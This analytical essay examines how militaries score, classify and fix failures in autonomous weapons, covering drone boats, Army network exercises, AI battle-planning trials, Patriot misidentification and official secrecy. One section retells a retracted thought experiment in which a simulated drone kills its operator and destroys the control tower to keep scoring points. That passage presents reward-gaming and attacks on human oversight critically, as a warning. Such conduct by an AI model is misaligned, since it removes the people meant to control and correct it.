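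The Navy had run into more serious trouble in May, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's command software. More than a dozen idled automatically because they didn't follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The episode came to light six months later in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), and the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the relevant passage. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and military personnel worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore.

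Even this apparently obvious failure is hard to score. If the designers meant a boat to stop when it couldn't follow its instructions, a scorer could write that the safety feature had worked, although a stopped boat isn't safe when other boats are moving around it. The failure rate is also hard to interpret. If 13 of the 30 boats stopped, the rate was 43 percent, but one bad software setting may have stopped all 13. In that case the Navy had found a single fault, which could stop every boat or none in the next exercise.

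In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances" and named Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Journal, which saw the report, said such comments were unusual in a document of that kind.

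The report is strong evidence that people close to the exercise thought the system was dangerous and were willing to say so in writing, but much weaker evidence about the company's conduct. "Misguidances" could mean that Anduril's representatives gave wrong technical advice in good faith or that they deliberately misled the sailors, and the published passage doesn't show which. The passage also gives no basis for calculating how likely a death was.

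The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sailors, because the Navy was describing the outcome that night and the sailors were worried about future exercises. Anduril admitted in a blog post that "We do fail … a lot" and called its failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", according to The Daily Upside and DroneXL (2025). Its spokesperson called the drone crashes that Reuters had reported "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. The company did not publish how many of those tests failed, so its failure rate can't be calculated.

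There is a public video of the collision in July. One boat stalled off the coast of California during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled boat at speed, rode over its deck and apparently kept going. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The video clearly shows that the second boat failed to avoid an obstacle, but not whether its sensors missed the obstacle, its software failed to respond to a warning, or a person was steering.

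The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the collision. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind its product's "safety, integrity and capability". The pause suggests that officials with access to better records doubted the software, though they may have had other reasons. Neither the unit nor the Pentagon would explain the pause.

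The Navy had been more willing to talk in April, when the office buying the boats used LinkedIn to announce a successful software demonstration, which it called "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". The Navy's announcements that spring did not mention the boats that stopped in May.

### Five accounts of Project Convergence Capstone 6

Army leaders declared Project Convergence Capstone 6 a success on 29 July 2026, the day it ended, and announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The press release lists "intense desert heat" among the conditions the network faced but does not mention that hardware overheated.

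The same leaders were franker in conversation. General Christopher LaNeve told reporters that there would be "some failures out here in the desert, and that's good", and that the Army would drop products that didn't perform as advertised. Ellis said that some of the technology couldn't handle the heat, but in the press release he says only that the network is "functional but not optimized". So the Army wasn't hiding the overheating, but a member of Congress who relied on the release wouldn't have learned of it.

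A verdict on the last day couldn't rest on a finished evaluation. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026) promises first results within seven days of an event and a full report within 60, which would put the report on this exercise in late September. Evaluators keep running estimates, so the leaders may have had some early data on 29 July. By 21 September, III Armored Corps was receiving the network's basic communications and computing equipment (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*), but according to GAO, the Army had planned to deliver it by the end of September anyway. The leaders' verdict is therefore better evidence of what the Army intended to do than of how the equipment had performed.

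Ellis's account is more convincing where soldiers agreed with it. Ellis says in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* that what really worked was the shared picture of where friendly and enemy troops were. Troops told DefenseScoop, whose reporter spent four days at the exercise, that the real-time location tracking was useful. They also reported overheated hardware, applications missing some of the data they needed, and "semi-frequent" connection problems.

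The soldiers, their general and Anduril all acknowledged overheating, so there is no reasonable doubt that it happened. Their accounts don't establish how often, because "semi-frequent" can't be turned into a failure rate and reporters spoke to dozens of people out of nearly 10,000. The heat was also expected, so it doesn't justify discarding the bad runs. Breaking Defense (2026) reported beforehand that the Army planned to see how the network coped with the Mojave before awarding further contracts.

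Soldiers' remarks also need careful scoring. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but that does not show that the drone failed. The drones had to share the airspace with other aircraft, so soldiers had limited time to fly and chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Another soldier said that his team had had no crashes since it began using an antenna that extends the drone's range, which is hard to score as a success because nobody has published the number of flights.

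Observers' notes were unusually important for the scouts who tested the drones, because the Army was disbanding their squadron. It held its final formation less than a week after its commander spoke to reporters. A spokesman said the lessons would still count because observers had recorded them and combined them for briefings to senior leaders. The next unit can no longer ask the squadron about batteries and overheating, so the notes on those problems will be most useful if they give numbers and conditions.

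The drone makers offered other explanations. A soldier had reported a 30-second delay and a set-up time of up to ten minutes with Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone. Joe Ailinger, a Teledyne spokesman, called the report of a delay "suspect" and said that the company had had very little time to train the operators. The Army had also kept the makers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without contractors' help, which Ailinger said made it hard to tell "operator error" from a malfunction.

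Shawn Theiss, whose company made a drone that took ten minutes to get airborne, told the Journal that it normally takes off within three minutes. He mentioned untrained soldiers, faults in another company's communications equipment, and the drone itself, which was more than three years old and might have had weak batteries.

These explanations could all be correct. Vendors know their own machines best, and poor training is a legitimate reason to repeat a trial, but not to delete the result, because troops in a war will also have old batteries and too little training. The 30-second delay should be easy to check against a log with accurate times. But the test command concentrated on the network, and although the organisers also collected feedback on the drones, it is unclear whether anyone kept such a log.

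A log could also show whether the drones were on the network at all. An official told Borgeson that the Army's first question about a new sensor was now "does it talk to NGC2?" Anduril told DefenseScoop that the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers the publication interviewed said the drones they tested were connected, and some didn't know.

The test command's own evaluation should be the best of these accounts, because it combines soldiers' comments with data from the machines. When DefenseScoop asked what the exercise had shown about the network, the command said the Army was still working on the results and had nothing to share. It also said that "this feedback loop is working" and that soldiers had better systems with every exercise. The command may have based this on earlier events, since its evaluators had seen vendors fix software problems between them, but outsiders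 can't check the claim without the results. Internal records can be much blunter than public ones, as a 2025 Army memo on the same network's security was.

Even the finished evaluation will have weak points. The command now accepts suitable data from any source, including vendors, which gives it more evidence but lets companies influence what it sees. Its staff are also new to some of the technology. AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies* reports that the Army had never had to evaluate AI or data meshes, which link separate stores of data.

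The Wall Street Journal published the harshest account in October. In ifeng's retelling, servers overheated, batteries went flat and wouldn't charge, and a gust of wind could send a drone into a hillside. Soldiers flew the drones for at most half their maximum endurance, to save power and avoid losing them, and they flew without AI assistance. The lack of AI assistance is hard to reconcile with DefenseScoop's report of a captain whose unit had three drones linked by swarm software, unless the two articles describe different flights.

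The Journal's reporters had no programme to protect, and they obtained information that the press release left out. A senior defence official told them that the Army had found shortcomings in its augmented-reality headsets and might not continue with them. An Army spokesman said that the headset project was on schedule. Both statements can be true, because a project can be on schedule even if the Army later cancels it.

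Journalists, however, have their own reasons to be selective, and a detail like the wet T-shirts is more newsworthy than a working radio. The Journal did report successes, including a commander who cut the time he needed to plan and issue a mission by two-thirds. But a visit arranged for the press can't establish how often anything failed during ten days of fighting.

### Battle plans written by AI

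In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH trials of AI planning tools, what an officer said also differed from what the service published. In September, Major General Robert Claude told a conference that the tools had written far more plans than human planners, and much faster, but that not all of the plans were viable. After a later round, the Air Force announced that 97 percent of the best machine-generated solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans.

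The tools may have improved between the two rounds, so the announcement doesn't show that Claude was wrong or that anyone suppressed his remark. But it seems to compare the best tool with the typical human team. Suppose six companies each bring a tool that writes a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and each tool writes 20 plans. The highest scorer will typically reach about 90 percent by luck alone. A fair comparison would use either the average or the best score for both sides.

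How judges define "viable" matters just as much. A plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon through cloud would pass if the judge checks only whether the weapon can reach the target, but fail if the judge also considers the weather. The judges should also not know which plans came from a machine, because an officer who expects AI to make strange mistakes, or to be brilliant, may grade accordingly.

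### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, gave a talk in London about a simulated drone. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of its conference, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but a human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

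News outlets around the world repeated the story within days. An Air Force spokeswoman then denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke." He said "we've never run that experiment" and that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The correction is probably true, since Hamilton withdrew the claim himself and nobody has produced any record of the simulation. A real simulation would have left a date, a software version, a scoring rule and a log of each run. But a sceptic has no log to check, and a force that had run such a test in secret might have issued the same denial. Some people therefore still tell the story as fact, while others treat it as proof that fears about AI weapons are invented.

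Neither conclusion follows. The scenario is a reasonable warning, because researchers have recorded many simulated agents that collected points in ways their designers hadn't intended. But it isn't a finding, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a drone would attack its operator or to check whether a repair worked.

The story may also have made it harder for the next officer to report a real result. The four sailors were in a much stronger position in 2025 because they wrote about an exercise with a known date, in a report that others could read. The Navy could dispute how dangerous the night had been, but it still had to explain what happened to more than a dozen boats.

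## Secrecy: who is allowed to read the result

Recording a failure may not help if the engineer who could repair it isn't allowed to read the report. Armed forces have good reasons to limit who reads about their weapons' faults, but the same limits keep bad results from people who would object to them. Outsiders usually can't tell which purpose a given limit serves.

### Four kinds of restriction

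American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much harm its release could do. A reader needs a clearance at the right level and a reason to know the contents. Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge was marked "SECRET NOFORN", which also excluded foreigners, even officers from allied forces. In a practice called derivative classification, anyone who repeats secret information in a new document has to mark that document to match, so even a one-page summary is secret if it describes a secret fault.

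Officials restrict the release of controlled unclassified information even though it is not secret. They used to stamp much of it "For Official Use Only". Even auditors have to wait while the Pentagon checks their drafts for it. According to GAO, the Pentagon returned almost 70 percent of these checks late in one six-month period of 2023.

Special-access programmes admit only people approved for that particular programme, whatever clearance they already hold. Secrecy at this level can limit the exercise as well as the report. If a jammer is too secret to switch on, for example, the exercise can't show whether a drone would fail against it. Secrecy at this level was also why control refused Red's second request to use chemical weapons in Millennium Challenge.

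Contractors' rights can block access even for people who have every clearance. In American defence contracts, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If a company used its own money, the government may be free to run the software but not to show the code to a rival firm that could look for the fault.

A contract may also fail to give testers the data they need. For example, testers of the T-7A training aircraft did not get timely access to test data, according to Briefly's *The Pentagon is pushing for speed*, a summary of a GAO report. Pentagon officials told GAO that they prefer government-owned software for wargames because they can see how it works. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a wargame to promote systems it sold, according to GAO's *Defense Analysis*. If the company owns the rules of such a game, the command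 may be unable to check its suspicion.

### Why a fault may have to stay secret

A published fault can tell an enemy how to defeat the system. This matters more for software than for most hardware, because every drone with the same version of a detector has the same blind spot. Suppose a test shows that the detector misses trucks under netting with wide stripes. An enemy who reads the report can buy the netting that week without understanding why it works. The developers may need months to collect new images, retrain the detector and test it again.

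In 2008 the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court, to protect information about the Patriot missile system's weaknesses and how it tells friend from foe. That information would be useful to an enemy pilot, but also to anyone trying to find out why a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003.

Failures can be fixed even when an exercise's results are secret. Joint Exercise Eligible Receiver 97 tested how well the United States could cope with cyberattacks. Its records stayed classified for many years, but people in the government who could act on the results had read them. According to the National Security Archive, the exercise led directly to the formation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

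The chance that an enemy will exploit a fault is a strong reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to hide it from cleared people who could help fix it. Suppose an enemy has a 2 percent chance each month of discovering a fault unaided. If only ten people may read the report and the repair takes two years, the enemy has a 38 percent chance of finding the fault before it is fixed. Now suppose that showing the report to 200 cleared people cuts the repair time to six months but adds a 5 percent chance that someone leaks it to the enemy. The total chance that the enemy learns of the fault in time falls to 16 percent. Sharing the report with the larger group remains safer until the chance of a leak reaches about 30 percent. If the extra readers don't speed up the repair, they only add risk.

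### The release of Van Riper's report

Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that seeks the release of government records, learned of Van Riper's report from a 2002 Army Times article that mentioned "a 20-page report". In 2013 he asked the Pentagon to review it for release. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the Defense Secretary's office, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, Central Command and the Army reviewed it. They released part of it in April 2024. Jones appealed against the remaining cuts. The Pentagon did not answer the Washington Post's questions about why the review had taken so long.

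Joint Forces Command's official 752-page report became public much earlier, in 2012 according to Jones or 2010 according to War on the Rocks. It called the exercise a "major milestone" and the loss of a carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". For at least a decade, the public could read the organiser's full account but not the losing side's main objections.

People filled in some of the missing information by guessing. In October 2002 the U.S. Naval Institute repeated a claim that Van Riper could not use chemical weapons because he would have had to attack live American troops. According to Van Riper's report, the reasons the exercise's controllers gave had nothing to do with live troops.

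There was a reasonable case for secrecy in August 2002. The United States invaded Iraq seven months later, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked the command which of the exercise's lessons applied there. A report on how to hide orders from American eavesdroppers would have interested Iraq's generals. Van Riper disagrees. He told Jones that, with the present redactions, the Pentagon "could have declassified it the next day".

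The cuts support him to some extent. In the released copy of *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the reviewers removed a list of missile warhead weights but left in the messages that control used to script the enemy's moves. They evidently thought that a real enemy could do little with those messages, at least by 2024. Every page of the report is marked secret, and individual paragraphs have no separate markings, so protecting the legitimate secrets about missiles also hid the scripting, even if nobody intended that.

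Van Riper's larger complaint was that "some of the things that we learned were never shared". He could not have known everything that cleared officers read afterwards, but the lessons clearly did not reach the public debate before the war.

### The 1997 missile-defence sensor test

A dispute over missile-defence software shows how secrecy can keep a technical question open for a decade. The software was meant to help an interceptor tell a warhead from decoys in space. TRW wrote it as a subcontractor to Rockwell, and Boeing took over Rockwell's part of the work in 1996.

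Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, told the company in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features needed to tell the objects apart. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon, and TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of any money recovered. She later added a claim that TRW had misreported the sensor's first flight, in June 1997.

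The contractors called that flight a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", but GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reports that the sensor's cooling malfunctioned and that it often detected targets where there were none. The contractors said that TRW's software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys in an analysis after the flight, but they had used only about one-third of the target signals and had trimmed the reference data, which described the expected signals, to match. Towards the end of the flight, the software had begun to mistake a decoy for the warhead, and the contractors left those data out, according to Fox News' *GAO*. Discarding data from a faulty sensor can be legitimate, but the result then applies only to the part of the flight covered by the remaining data.

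Two groups checked the software for the government. Nichols Research, which already worked for the programme office, tested it on simulated targets and supplied it in advance with perfect data on how those targets would look. The Phase One Engineering Team, a group of scientists from federally funded research centres, used data from the flight but did not process the raw signals itself. GAO concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Department of Justice nevertheless relied mainly on their reports when it decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

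In May 2000 Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the White House chief of staff, John Podesta. He alleged that the contractors had misrepresented the test and that the simplest decoys could defeat the system, and he enclosed documents that Schwartz had given him. He sent a copy to the director of DOT&E, who passed it to the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon body that ran the programme. Its security office ruled that the letter contained classified information.

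Postol saw this as an attempt to silence him, but GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) attributes it to a Pentagon investigator's mistakes. He had done a poor job of blacking out parts of secret documents so that Schwartz could use them at home, and had skipped a required check by the missile-defence organisation. Its staff later recognised the text in Postol's enclosures. GAO found that officials had followed the rules, and Postol told GAO he had realised that someone might have released secrets by accident. Still, the rules let an organisation decide how much of an accusation against its own programme the public could read.

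In June 2000, three security officers made an unscheduled visit to Postol's office and tried to get him to read a classified letter about the problem. Postol refused because he believed reading it would prevent him from criticising the programme in public. The officers said they had behaved properly. Any critic with a clearance must choose between reading the secret evidence, which may mean having to stop talking about it, and being easily dismissed as uninformed.

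Postol's opponents later made that argument. He had also accused members of the Phase One team from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory of research misconduct. An MIT inquiry in 2002 identified six questions that needed investigation. The Missile Defense Agency, as the Pentagon organisation had been renamed, classified the inquiry's report and denied MIT's investigators access to it. An MIT review in 2006 blamed the government for most of the resulting delay, according to Physics Today's *MIT Panel Says Pentagon, Not University, Caused Delay in Investigating Research-Fraud Allegations* (2006).

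The Pentagon then appointed Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's office for scientific research. He found the allegations unsubstantiated and said it was unjust to accuse people "based on half a report", according to The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper. His objection was fair, since Postol had worked from a version with the classified parts blacked out. But Godfrey worked for the Pentagon and had no power to compel witnesses, and most outsiders could not check his reading of the classified parts.

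Ghosroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on GAO's review, wrote to Congressman Howard Berman that GAO had changed the main question. Berman had asked whether anyone had falsified or covered up test data. GAO instead asked whether the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations to the programme office. It concluded that they had, in documents dated between August 1997 and April 1998, and reported that officials recalled hearing about all the problems at the end of August 1997. Ghosroy believed that someone had invented the August conversation.

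The charge of invention is unproven, though GAO acknowledges in its report that neither side could produce a record of the conversation. The change to the question is easier to verify because both versions are in writing. According to Ghosroy's letter, GAO's inspector general found little wrong beyond a failure to tell Berman formally about the change. GAO staff answered earlier complaints by pointing out that they had interviewed both Schwartz and Postol and had described the limits of the two technical reviews.

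The public record shows that the sensor malfunctioned, that the contractors used flattering words, and that they told the programme office about the main limitations in writing within ten months, but not whether the software could tell the warhead from the decoys or whether anyone meant to deceive. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud, but GAO was examining disclosure and could not have ruled fraud out. The Pentagon and the contractors called the report irrelevant because the programme had since chosen a Raytheon design instead.

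Courts did not settle such questions either. Schwartz brought a separate suit against Raytheon, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its dismissal in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) because the case threatened military secrets. Judge Winter, of a federal appeals court, had upheld a dismissal for a similar reason in 1991, in a suit alleging that a frigate's missile defences had failed to stop an attack. Nobody tested the claims in open court, so these rulings are not evidence that the weapons worked.

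### Finding old wargames and overseeing secret programmes

Even people with clearances have trouble finding old results. The Pentagon created a central repository for wargames in 2015, but GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that the department's information systems for wargames didn't share data with one another. The repository could hold nothing above the secret level, most organisations didn't have to use it, and several officials who worked on wargames didn't know it existed. Some results went unrecorded or never left the organisation that produced them.

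An officer planning a game about drone swarms might miss an earlier failure because the file was top secret or because nobody had uploaded it. The second problem is much easier to fix. GAO recommended a common approach to sharing wargame data, and the Pentagon agreed, but as of December 2025 it had not updated GAO on the work.

Restricted access can also undermine a game's design. Officials told GAO that outside organisations sometimes designed wargames without the relevant secret data, which made the outcomes less realistic and led players to false conclusions. The Marine Corps said that a shortage of suitable rooms severely limited its most highly classified games. It was building a $79 million centre that it expected to double its output.

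The same shortage affects the Pentagon's independent testers. DOT&E lost secure workspace as well as staff in 2025, which made it harder to oversee classified work, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted its access to test data for about two months. DOT&E depends on a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own. GAO also asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programmes that are not major acquisitions. Without one, a small, secret AI project could escape DOT&E's oversight, which is supposed to make up for the lack of public scrutiny.

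GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that this was a risk, not a confirmed case. An undocumented fault is worse than a secret one in one respect, because a later review would have no report to release.

### Leaks

People sometimes leak information when official channels fail. *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002) reports that Army Times obtained an e-mail Van Riper had sent to colleagues. The e-mail's details mattered less than the fact that the resulting article revealed the existence of a report. Without that article, Jones would not have known what to request 11 years later.

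Faults that are easy to describe are more likely to leak. A reporter can fit "rigged" in a headline, but not Van Riper's three possible explanations for Blue's trouble at the islands. If a detector's accuracy has slipped from 90 to 84 percent since the last software update, the drop could lead to a lost battle, but it would probably not make anyone angry enough to call a reporter. Officials also leak good results, at less personal risk, because their superiors are unlikely to look for the source of a favourable story.

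The people who speak out are unusual too. Van Riper had retired five years earlier, and Postol was a university professor. A captain with 12 years of service and a family in military housing has much more to lose. An employee who leaks can lose their clearance and therefore their career. Giving secret defence information to a newspaper can also be a crime under the Espionage Act, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. American law gives some protection to people who go to an inspector general or Congress instead, but Schwartz's case suggests that this may help little at first. By her account, TRW fired her for a complaint she had made inside the company.

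A leak can also harm the force it is meant to help. The leaker may not know that a harmless-looking detail, such as the date of a test, would let an enemy match the report to radio signals it recorded that day. Readers also get only what the leaker had and chose to share, so they can learn that a failure happened, but seldom how many runs succeeded.

### Protecting a capability or a reputation

The American executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. This is hard to enforce, because a report on a failure is often both dangerous to release and embarrassing. A classification marking is also weak evidence that a report needs to be secret. According to the Center for Effective Government, GAO found that 26 percent of the 111 classified Pentagon documents it sampled were misclassified.

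A cleared reader can do better by taking the report sentence by sentence and asking what an enemy would do differently after reading it. For an imaginary drone, the answers might be:

| Sentence in the report | Use to an enemy before the repair | Use after every copy is repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector misses trucks under netting with wide stripes | Buy the netting | Little, unless the new version has a related weakness |
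| The drone failed in 14 of 40 runs | Some encouragement to attack it | Little |
| Control restarted the exercise three times | Almost none | None |
| The manager knew about the fault before ordering 200 more | None, if the fault itself is blacked out | None |

The bottom two sentences could damage a career but would be nearly useless to an enemy. If officials withhold only those two, they are probably protecting a reputation. More often they withhold the whole document, and the reader then has reason to ask why they did not black out only the first sentence.

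The case for secrecy is also weaker if officials would have published a success from the same test. An office that announces a 90 percent hit rate in daylight can't easily argue that hit rates are secret when the figure at night is 40 percent. It may still have a reason to withhold only the night figure, since advertising a strength may deter an enemy and advertising a weakness may invite an attack. But officials should then be able to say what they expect the enemy to do with the night figure.

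In 2000 DOT&E's director, Philip Coyle, made 50 recommendations for testing the national missile-defence system. The Pentagon withheld his report from Congress for more than eight months, then handed it over marked "For Official Use Only", and a congressional subcommittee published it in June 2001. By early 2004 the Pentagon had classified the recommendations as secret, according to a letter from two members of the House Committee on Government Reform (2004). They complained that, since anyone could already read the recommendations online, classifying them would only prevent Congress from debating the programme in public.

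The two were critics of the programme, but their argument is convincing. The Pentagon might have had good reason to classify a list of recommendations it had not yet followed, since the list could point to current weaknesses. It is much harder to see what it gained by classifying the old text. But late classification is not always suspicious. Officials classified Postol's letter only after he had made his accusations, but he had enclosed passages from documents that were already secret.

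The most useful evidence of whether officials are withholding a report to keep a fault from an enemy is who has asked for it and been refused. Officials with that motive still have every reason to show the report to the cleared engineers who maintain the software and to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. They may refuse because the report touches on a special-access programme, and a reader admitted to that programme can confirm whether it does. If it doesn't, and the engineers still can't see the report, officials are probably withholding it for another reason.

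## Why some recorded failures are fixed and others are left

People who could fix a fault sometimes read the report on it and leave it unfixed. The best-documented example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew, after exercises had repeatedly shown that the signal for recognising friendly aircraft was unreliable. In 1991, by contrast, the Patriot's programmers corrected a different fault within five days of hearing about it, although the correction reached the battery that most needed it one day late.

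### How a Patriot battery tells a missile from an aircraft

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the radar picture on screens. The computer calculates each object's height, speed and path, compares them with stored criteria, and displays a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile. In its most automatic mode, it can also fire unless a soldier stops it.

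One of those types is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. Crews may fire at one in self-defence. The stored criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), and were therefore so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

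The friend-or-foe signal is supposed to prevent this mistake. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. Allied aircraft over Iraq used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. A correct Mode 4 reply stops the computer from classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. But a missing reply doesn't prove that an object is hostile, because the transponder may have broken down or the battery may not have the right codes.

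Trusting the computer is reasonable when the enemy fires many missiles. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would have been wrong.

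### The two shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at the correct speed and height. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it marked as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe signal and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

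The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the aircrew didn't know about. The most likely cause was a power failure, which the cockpit warning didn't always show. The transponder had passed its ground check, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had responded to any signal during the flight. The missile battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded and no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that link, the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace.

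The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an Army human-factors researcher who studied the shootdowns, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but the difference affects which repair to choose. A crew might make a radio call in a minute, but in ten seconds it depends almost entirely on the software and the signal.

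On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was targeting it, but no one was hurt. The battery's crew had reportedly taken cover and left it on automatic.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter with one Patriot unit, described other false alarms, in which screens showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing or where there were American aircraft. At one point a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!", according to The Register's *Patriot missile*. Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had challenged the 1997 missile-defence test, suspected that radars placed too close together were creating false targets. He also inferred from the British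 summary that the battery that hit the Tornado had not been recording its data. If he was right, investigators had to rely on the crew's account for much of what had appeared on the screen.

### What exercises and tests had already shown

The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq. It called this "not exactly a surprise" because the problem had been "seen in many training exercises". Its members were "puzzled" that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

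An Army briefing on the lessons of the war also said that past exercises and tests in the region had shown that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. In those exercises, so many radars queried the transponders at once that some became overloaded. Philip Coyle, the former director of DOT&E, told the publication that joint tests had revealed communication problems in identifying aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. He had described some of the causes in an official report in 1995.

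Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of reports from the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. A series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades had not fully fixed this, and crews' training didn't cover it.

The Tornado shootdown required both problems, since either a correct Mode 4 reply or a better classification would have stopped the shot. The evidence that people knew about them is good but imprecise. The board's account and the briefing were both written with hindsight, and neither gives a failure rate or names an exercise. They may also describe the same exercises. Coyle's 1995 report and the old test results are stronger evidence because they date from before the deaths.

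Exercises can also make a fault like this look less dangerous than it is. Suppose that 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, and that one in 1,000 of those also looks like a missile to a battery that is ready to fire. An exercise with 500 flights would record about 25 silent aircraft but have only a one-in-40 chance of producing a simulated shootdown. In a war with 41,000 flights, the same rates would produce about two shootdowns. These numbers are invented, but with rates like them, officers could see the fault in every exercise and come to regard it as a nuisance.

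### Why the fault was left

No single organization could fix the friend-or-foe signal alone, because the Army ran the batteries that sent the query, while the Air Force, the Navy and several allies ran the aircraft that replied. The Defense Science Board observed that the identification problem went beyond the Patriot. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Raytheon's spokesman quoted this observation and added that the Army had taken action but "only they can talk about it". He was right about who was responsible for the wider problem, but his answer was also convenient for Raytheon, which built the Patriot.

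The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War further reduced the pressure to fix misclassification. According to Hawley, its "seeming success" against Iraqi Scud missiles encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system, and the officers responsible for using it went along with the developers' lack of urgency about the problem. That success was doubtful. The project manager had said that the Patriot was successful against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it. A congressional panel estimated that the Patriot destroyed no more than four of 47 Scuds.

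Everyone also assumed that the crew would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested this. As engineers automated more of the work, soldiers went from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted mainly of drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. When crews struggled in tests, officials often called this an isolated training problem that units could fix later. Hawley writes that most of these problems "were never actually addressed".

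Hawley worked for the Army laboratory that studies human performance, so he had a professional interest in showing that human performance matters. But he aimed much of his criticism at his own colleagues, who had kept using methods designed for manual weapons. He found no discussion in their old assessments of whether crews could still supervise the machine. The test reports therefore recorded the symptoms but not how serious they were.

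### What changed after 2003

The British repair was simpler because their part of the problem was inside their own aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a friend-or-foe check with a control authority after each take-off. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

The Army began to change the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board had called for more human control, better links to other air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A large software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the faults from the war. The Army also added a coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer have to decide whether to fire with so little information.

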